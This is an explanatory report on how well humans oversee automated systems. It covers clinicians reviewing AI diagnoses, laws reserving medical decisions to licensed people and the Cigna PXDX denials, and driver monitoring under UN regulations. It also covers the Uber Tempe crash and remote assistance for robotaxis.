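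Radiologists can also give software too little weight. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI model ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists, but access to it did not improve their average accuracy. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, attributes this to "automation neglect", according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. In the formula, automation bias lowers d and automation neglect raises w, so warnings against automation bias can worsen automation neglect.

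### Doctors working with language models

AI that reads scans gives a mark or a score, whereas a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gives a diagnosis with fluent reasons. In the best-known early trial, from 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the doctors had access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, and half had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez.

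Later trials have been more favourable to doctors with AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared workflows in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both workflows improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. It also reports that a second trial by Goh and colleagues (2025) found that doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer over them.

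Treatment plans show a similar gap between doctors using AI and AI alone. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 American generalists on cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. The generalists answered two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Many hardly used the model, and those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges with it. They often left out the model's good advice. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own or the model's.

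Wu and colleagues also measured the errors of AI systems working without a doctor. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. Omissions are hard for reviewers to catch because they can approve every recommendation without noticing that one is missing.

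For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians then saw the answers of an AI system called CORA, with its sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The paper's counts show how well the physicians reviewed CORA's answers. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%). The physicians gave the right answer in 31 of those 92 (34%), but a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right (10%). They made 128 errors in total, compared with 215 before they saw CORA's answers and 92 if they had copied them all. To make as few errors as CORA alone, they would have had to correct its errors at 7 times the rate at which they rejected its correct answers, but the actual ratio was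 about 3. These were exam questions, so the result is weak evidence of what the physicians would have noticed in a real patient.

Physicians deferred to CORA more often when they thought a cited source supported its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When they started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When they started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases with apparent support, compared with 23 of 25 without.

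Training does not stop doctors from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered critical evaluation of its output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Doctors given only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If scores on the three unaltered cases were unaffected, scores on the other three must have fallen by an average of about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, so the effect on those who read them was probably larger.

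### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields. Teams of humans and AI outperformed humans alone by a medium-sized effect (Hedges' g of 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone (g of −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining the two tended to improve performance when the human was the better partner and reduce it when the AI was.

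Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, drawing on 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Teams of humans and AI again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work.

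A hospital that has radiologists and is considering software should compare the team of radiologists and software with the radiologists alone, and here the evidence favours buying the software. If the hospital already has good software and relies on radiologists to correct it, it should compare the team with the software alone, and here the evidence is much less encouraging. The averages come from very different tasks, so they cannot show what will happen with any particular product, but anyone who claims that a reviewer makes an accurate system safer should have to provide evidence.

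In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This correlation across studies may have other causes, but the largest trial of AI in breast screening also divided the work and produced some of the best results.

### MASAI: using AI to direct attention

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

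The rule cut the number of readings by 44%. This is close to the 45% expected if about a tenth of mammograms score 10, since 1,000 women would then require 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. The second readings also go to the mammograms that contain most of the cancers. In a separate study of past mammograms, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found.

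Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. This could still have hidden a danger. A radiologist who sees a low score may relax and miss a cancer that the software has missed too, and nobody would know until the woman developed symptoms. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the results:

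| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal because the upper limit was below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, but it does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The higher sensitivity was statistically significant and came without more false alarms.

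The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Early treatment may save some of these women, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

MASAI is strong evidence that a radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists without it, at least with this software and this screening programme. It did not test how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught or how well the software would have done alone, so it does not contradict the experiments on automation bias. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, compared AI alone with two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rate for AI alone as 0.98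 times that of two radiologists (interval 0.93 to 1.04), and the rate for one radiologist plus AI as 1.04 times that of two radiologists (1.00 to 1.09). Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore seems to have raised detection a little in that trial.

### Do clinicians lose their skill?

A reviewer can catch errors only if she could have done the task herself, and regular use of AI might erode that ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to spot polyps, growths in the bowel, at the end of 2021. The study compared examinations from the three months before that date with later ones done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later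 ones.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But the study was not randomised, and patients in the later period were younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more often men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detection were still 0.69 times as high in the later period (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than the AI could have influenced the findings.

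A prospective Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards, but once the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics, the share afterwards was no better than before.

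The Norwegian trial makes a large, general loss of skill less likely. For experienced doctors, the odds of detection after the software was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, and the interval (0.76 to 1.12) excludes a fall as steep as the Polish estimate. But only six of the doctors were experienced, and the measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so doctors could have become worse at spotting tiny adenomas without affecting the result.

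Even the Polish result would not justify abandoning the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, a clinic's overall detection rate rises as long as it uses AI in more than about 43% of examinations. The loss would matter most during an outage, or for a doctor who moves to a clinic without the software. It would also matter if the hospital relied on doctors to notice polyps that the software had missed.

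### Laws that reserve the decision to a licensed person

Some legislators have responded to AI in medicine by requiring a qualified person to make the decision. California's SB 1120, the "Physicians Make Decisions Act", has applied to health insurers since January 2025. Insurers often refuse to pay for care that they consider medically unnecessary. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains that under the law, only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and AI may not deny, delay or modify care on this ground. Insurers may still use AI in their reviews, but Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* notes that the tool must then rely on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only on general data.

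Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and notes, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

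The ban on therapeutic conversations is fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a chatbot is talking to clients. The duty to approve a treatment plan is harder to enforce, because a signature does not show whether the therapist has read the plan.

A case from insurance shows that doctors can sign off on an algorithm's output with almost no review. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. If they did not match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 15,000 hours if each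 claim had taken three minutes. A former Cigna doctor said that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Cigna also said the claim that its doctors could reject claims without examining them was "incorrect", but declined to give details. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that colleagues used the system to reject claims quickly.

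A rule that only a licensed doctor may deny a claim would not have prevented this, because licensed doctors signed the denials. Many states already required such a review, and California's regulations required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". SB 1120 usefully ties the decision to the patient's own records, since a doctor who never opens the file cannot meet that standard. But it sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would need data on how doctors actually work. Cigna had such data. It sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled, and one doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months.

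Cigna also had a financial incentive to avoid careful review. A normal denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the claims, so careful review would often have cost more than paying. Batch denials made it cheaper to refuse such claims than to pay them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions is therefore as important here as time, because a reviewer is a weak safeguard if her employer profits whenever she agrees with the software.

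### Making review work better

A common proposal is that clinicians should form their own opinion before they see the AI's. This gives the hospital a record of their independent opinion, but it does not stop them from deferring to the AI afterwards. Chanda and colleagues' physicians always answered first, yet they abandoned their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were initially right and CORA was wrong. ScreenTrustCAD used a stricter method, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a case went to a group discussion if either of them or the AI flagged it. This keeps the initial opinions independent, but it saves no reading time and gives the group more cases to discuss.

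Showing clinicians how uncertain the AI is has better experimental support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the traffic light came from other models, it could flag errors that ChatGPT was confident about. It would fail when all the models made the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer might make doctors less careful.

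The AI can also stay silent when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias but led clinicians to miss more cases of disease, possibly because they took silence to mean that nothing was wrong. A message that the software could not assess the scan may therefore be safer than a blank screen.

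The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found larger gains over unaided humans in experiments where the AI explained itself. But in a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not undo the effect of biased advice. *AI Consilium* reports another study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors. The format of the explanation seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists made 2,020 assessments with AI advice in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most, while radiologists were at greater risk of following wrong advice when it came as a list of possible diagnoses. Reasoning gives a radiologist claims to check against the image, which a list mostly does not.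 Explanations are therefore worth testing for each product, but a hospital should measure whether they help doctors reject wrong answers, not just whether doctors find them convincing.

A hospital could also plant the errors of a compliance test in routine work, where reviewers would not expect them, and correct each one before it could affect a patient. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The hospital would measure the catch rate d with planted errors and the rate of wrong overrides w with archived cases whose outputs were correct. Regular tests might also keep reviewers alert. The experiments by Dratsch, Qazi and their colleagues show that researchers can plant convincing errors, but the experiments did not test whether doing so regularly makes clinicians more careful.

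Protected time is necessary, as the Cigna case shows, but it is not enough. The doctors in the 2025 trial in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Screening radiologists have far less time per case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that they read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. A programme that cut its readings by 44%, as MASAI did, could spend part of the saved time on the mammograms where the radiologist and the software disagree. A trial could use the planted cases to measure whether this catches more errors.

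## Drivers who must supervise or take over

A driver who has to correct a car may have two seconds to do it, while a radiologist who doubts the software can look at the scan for another minute. People often confuse a level 2 driver, who supervises throughout, with a level 3 fallback user, who takes over on request.

If a car's sensors miss a mattress on the motorway, the driver of a level 2 car must notice it and steer around it. In a level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat may be reading an email, so the system is responsible for avoiding the mattress. If the system cannot continue, it must detect this and alert the person in time for them to take over.

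Some level 2 cars require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and others do not. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) describes the same duty for drivers of both, which is to supervise the car and resume control without hesitation. It avoids the term "hands-free", which could suggest that drivers may use their hands for something else. Some cars offer more than one level of automation, so the driver's job can change during a trip.

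### Bainbridge's ironies

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising an automated system and taking over from it are both hard. The paper dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave the parts they do not know how to automate to people. The operator then has to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

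Monitoring is hard because even a highly motivated person can watch a mostly unchanging display for only about half an hour. Taking over is also hard, since skills fade without practice and the operator needs time to work out what is going on. A level 3 car may give its user ten seconds to take over, whereas some plant operators Bainbridge described arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

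Her last irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. For training, car buyers mostly get a manual. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers level 2 systems, requires manufacturers to provide free and understandable information, but acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers read it.

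### How a level 2 car monitors its driver

Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, incorporates much of Bainbridge's argument, stating that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less. The car must therefore monitor the driver's hands and gaze. It can detect hands through small steering movements or a touch sensor in the wheel, and it usually tracks the eyes with a camera. The older rules, in Regulation 79, required the car to monitor only the hands and allowed 15 seconds before the first warning and 30 before an audible one.

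If the driver looks away at more than 10 km/h, Regulation 171 sets these latest times for the car's response:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more forcefully, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 469 m |
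| 18 seconds | Begin an automatic stop | 650 m |

The limits for taking hands off the wheel are looser. The first request may come after 10 seconds if the car can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, and the automatic stop may begin as late as 30 seconds after the driver lets go.

A manufacturer may act sooner, but a car that only just complies allows considerable inattention. A look back at the road can count as renewed attention after only 200 milliseconds, if that is long enough for the situation. Without further safeguards, a driver could read a message for four seconds, glance up and carry on reading without triggering a warning. The regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away, for example by making the driver look at the road for longer, but lets them choose the method.

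Lockout is also a mild penalty. The car has to lock the driver out of the system only after prolonged inattention has led it to begin more than one automatic stop, and the lockout can end when the driver next restarts the car.

The regulation states that current monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A camera can show that a driver is facing the road, but not that the driver has noticed the brake lights ahead. Two further UN regulations from 2026 have the same limit. Regulation 182 covers warnings about signs of fatigue (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026), and Regulation 183 covers warnings about prolonged looks away from the driving task (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026).

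### Manoeuvres the driver has not confirmed

Under Regulation 171, the driver can command a manoeuvre such as a lane change, or the car can propose one and wait for the driver to confirm. The car can also start a manoeuvre itself, giving notice at least 3 seconds ahead where possible and then going ahead unless the driver intervenes. The 2024 text left blank most of the specific rules for these system-initiated manoeuvres and for hands-off driving.

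In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed amendments that let driver assistance systems initiate manoeuvres while the driver's hands are off the wheel on motorways, or on the wheel on all types of road, including city streets. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group in Brussels, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that looking towards the road does not prove a driver is ready to act. A driver whose mind is elsewhere lacks the awareness needed to prevent a crash, yet remains legally responsible for everything the car does.

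The objection is strong because the amendments change what happens when a driver is not paying attention. If the driver is daydreaming, a car that needs confirmation stays in its lane, while one that only has to give notice overtakes. The regulation forbids a manoeuvre when the car detects that the driver is disengaged, but it also states that the car cannot directly detect daydreaming.

Supporters of the change argue that continuous assistance prevents more common mistakes. Slides from a 2021 event held by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, list speeding, short following distances and misjudgements among the main contributors to crashes. According to ITU (2021), continuous assistance reduces drivers' workload and could encourage them to keep their distance, obey speed limits and react to hazards earlier. These benefits are plausible,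 but a car can provide most of them without starting a lane change by itself.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in 2026 after testing it for more than 18 months. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW concludes that strict, continuous monitoring of the driver makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance. This monitoring can lead to warnings and a temporary lockout, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach*.

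RDW also holds that the system improves road safety when drivers use it correctly. This does not address how many drivers do so, which is the point in dispute. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC says that RDW's position is hard to reconcile with the evidence and that the system appears to go beyond even the amended rules. In 2024, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. They studied older systems from BMW and Nissan, so their result casts doubt on a general safety benefit but does not settle whether Tesla's system has one.

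Evidence from the US gives some reason to doubt the monitoring. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. The films don't show how common this is, and cars sold in the US do not have to meet Regulation 171. But a camera should detect a sleeping driver much more easily than a daydreaming one.

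European regulators will have difficulty learning from crashes involving driver-assistance systems. US manufacturers must report these crashes to NHTSA, but the EU has no central agency that monitors them. On 31 March 2026, the NTSB issued a finding on Ford's BlueCruise, which several European countries already allow for hands-off motorway driving. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that Europe has no equivalent body to examine how BlueCruise performs there. It also asks the Commission to postpone a vote on Tesla's system until it has public answers to the American authorities' questions. Member states may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", a more accurate name for level 2.

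### Attention on real roads

Studies on public roads support Bainbridge's argument about monitoring. In 2021, Morando and colleagues analysed 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot, the company's older level 2 system. The drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than while driving manually afterwards. Part of that difference may arise because drivers choose to look away when the road is easy and resume control when it becomes difficult.

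Attention can also decline as drivers get used to a system. In a four-week trial that Reagan and colleagues published in 2021, a small group of drivers used a Volvo with level 2 assistance. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

Warnings change what drivers do, though not always in the way regulators want. In 2024, the IIHS reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, because the car detected steering force rather than touch. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated fell by almost two thirds. The drivers had learned to respond sooner, but they spent more time looking away from the road or doing other things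 around the time of the warnings. Fewer escalated warnings are therefore weak evidence that drivers are paying more attention.

All three studies are small or limited to one manufacturer, and better monitoring may produce better results. ISO notes that the effects on attention depend on how the manufacturer implements the system. A test of warning times does not show whether drivers who pass the camera's attention check also notice hazards the car has missed, so a regulator could ask for evidence of that.

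### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in the dark and away from a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. Uber hoped to build a driverless car, but the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, had the same job as a level 2 driver, which was to watch the road and correct the system.

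The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructed what the system did as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Changed back to "other", placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
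| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle again, fully in its path, and delayed its response for one second |
| 0.2 | Started to slow the car and sounded an alert |

Vasquez took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The sensors had detected her in time, but the software misinterpreted their data. It did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking after false alarms, and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigators, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

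Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, including most of the last six seconds, and looked up about one second before the impact. Her defence was that she was only listening to the show and was checking work messages on another device. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 57 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour, so Vasquez would have had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before the impact to stop in time.

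The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and Uber had no dedicated safety division. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

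In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The outcome fits Green's warning that human oversight lets an organisation shift blame to the overseer. Vasquez had the controls and a view of the road, so she had much of the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require. But Uber had given one person a monotonous job, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and ignored recordings that could have revealed the problem. This doesn't excuse her watching a phone, but Uber could have foreseen and reduced the risk that she would be distracted.

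### Ten seconds to take over

At level 3, the user no longer has to watch a car that rarely fails, but must still take over when needed. UN Regulation 157, from 2020, governs level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally limited them to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

The user may look away, for example to read, but must stay awake and available to take over. The car checks for signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, and must have detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the user, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it requests a takeover.

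Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h and detects roadworks it cannot handle. It signals the user to take over and continues to drive. If the user does not respond, the car intensifies the request within 4 seconds and adds a vibration or similar signal. The user can take over by steering, or by taking hold of the wheel while looking at the road or mirrors. If the user still does not respond, the car starts an automatic stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request.

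At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the usual maximum for the automatic stop, adds another 163 metres. The car may therefore need to detect a situation it can't handle more than half a kilometre ahead, which is easy for a motorway exit on a map but hard for a patch of fog. If it can plan for an event, it must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before reaching it. After a severe failure, it may begin the automatic stop immediately, so the user cannot count on having ten seconds.

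### Reacting and regaining awareness

Ten seconds seems generous compared with the average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds that Zhang and colleagues (2019) found across 129 studies, most of them in simulators. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a task that required them to look away from the road.

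The average reaction time is a poor basis for a time limit, because the limit has to accommodate slow users too. Zhang and colleagues found that reaction times varied more in situations where the average was longer. Holding a phone may therefore delay the slowest users by more than the average increase.

Takeover time also measures only the first reaction, such as touching the wheel, steering or braking. To test how long people need to understand the traffic around them, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the other cars. Errors in position stopped falling at about 7 to 12 seconds, but errors in speed were still falling at 20 seconds. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control to steer steadily again.

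A fast reaction can make a takeover worse. If the user grasps the wheel and looks ahead after 2.7 seconds, Regulation 157 lets the car hand over control then, before the user is likely to know what is in the next lane. A user who first checked the mirrors for seven seconds would know more but would score worse on takeover time. Tests should also measure what happens after the takeover, such as whether the user swerves into an occupied lane.

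### Readiness under Regulation 185

Regulation 185, which covers automated driving systems more generally, deals with some of these problems. Its drafters first wrote that the car should check whether the user's gaze was on "a" driving task relevant area. ETSC, the Netherlands, the UK and Canada proposed changing "a" to "the", and the drafting group accepted this. The change matters because a user about to change lanes needs to have checked more than the windscreen. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed guidance, under which the relevant area can include the mirrors, side windows, windscreen and instruments. Whether a look at one zone is enough depends on the situation.

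Regulation 171 does not count a level 2 driver's look at the dashboard as attention to the road. A fallback user has more reason to look there, because the instruments may show what the car is doing. Another proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would clarify that the car must continuously give the user enough information to take over, for example through coloured lighting or dashboard symbols. These signals help the user know which mode the car is in, but the user still needs to look at the traffic.

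Manufacturers also have to test takeovers on people who represent the expected users. The draft guidance would not let them rely on engineers alone, and encourages them to justify the number of participants. If 30 people all take over successfully, the formula for failure-free miles rules out a failure rate above about 10% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 people without a failure.

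The regulation classifies driving features rather than whole cars. A feature that relies on a fallback user is an ADSF-1, and one that does not is an ADSF-2, so the same car could need a fallback user in the city but not on the motorway. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, wants the fallback user's role to be clear and the same under different rules (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). The distinction affects ordinary situations as well as emergencies. If a police officer directs traffic away from a crash, an ADSF-1 may hand control to the fallback user. If an ADSF-2 cannot follow the officer's instructions itself, the manufacturer has to provide another solution, such as letting the officer drive or having someone intervene remotely.

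## Remote staff who assist driverless cars

A driverless robotaxi has no fallback user. If its software cannot handle a closed road or a police officer's hand signals, any human help must come from the company's operations centre.

Much of what the public knows about this work comes from an inquiry by letter that Edward Markey, a US senator, made in February 2026. He questioned Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff, and his office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies describe these staff as advisers and say the cars can drive safely without them. However, a school-bus incident in Austin and a power cut in San Francisco show that a wrong or late answer from remote staff can still cause harm.

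### Monitoring, assistance, driving and stopping

Besides remote assistance and remote driving, staff can do remote monitoring, which means watching one or more cars for signs of trouble. They can also do remote stopping, which means ordering a car to halt. The car then carries out the order.

One employee may do more than one of these jobs. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's rules for autonomous vehicles, remote assistants do not drive, but they must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path. They may also help after a crash. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

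A slow connection matters most for remote driving. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car covers 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and 8.7 metres at 65. Nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance, where the car is often stationary while it waits.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents wait in a pool until a car sends a request, and do not monitor cars. This spares them the dull watching that Bainbridge warned about, but it relies on the software to detect when the car needs help.

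### From question to answer

Aurora's staff cannot remotely drive its driverless trucks. They can make suggestions, but a truck acts on them only when it can do so safely, as Interiano explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). The other companies describe remote assistance in much the same way.

In an example from Motional's letter, a robotaxi reaches a pick-up area where something blocks its lane. It stops and sends an agent information about the scene, with a plan for getting through. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to reach the outer lane. The software then checks the surroundings again. If the sensors detect an object in the new path, the car stays where it is, whatever the agent advised. Otherwise it makes the lane changes itself.

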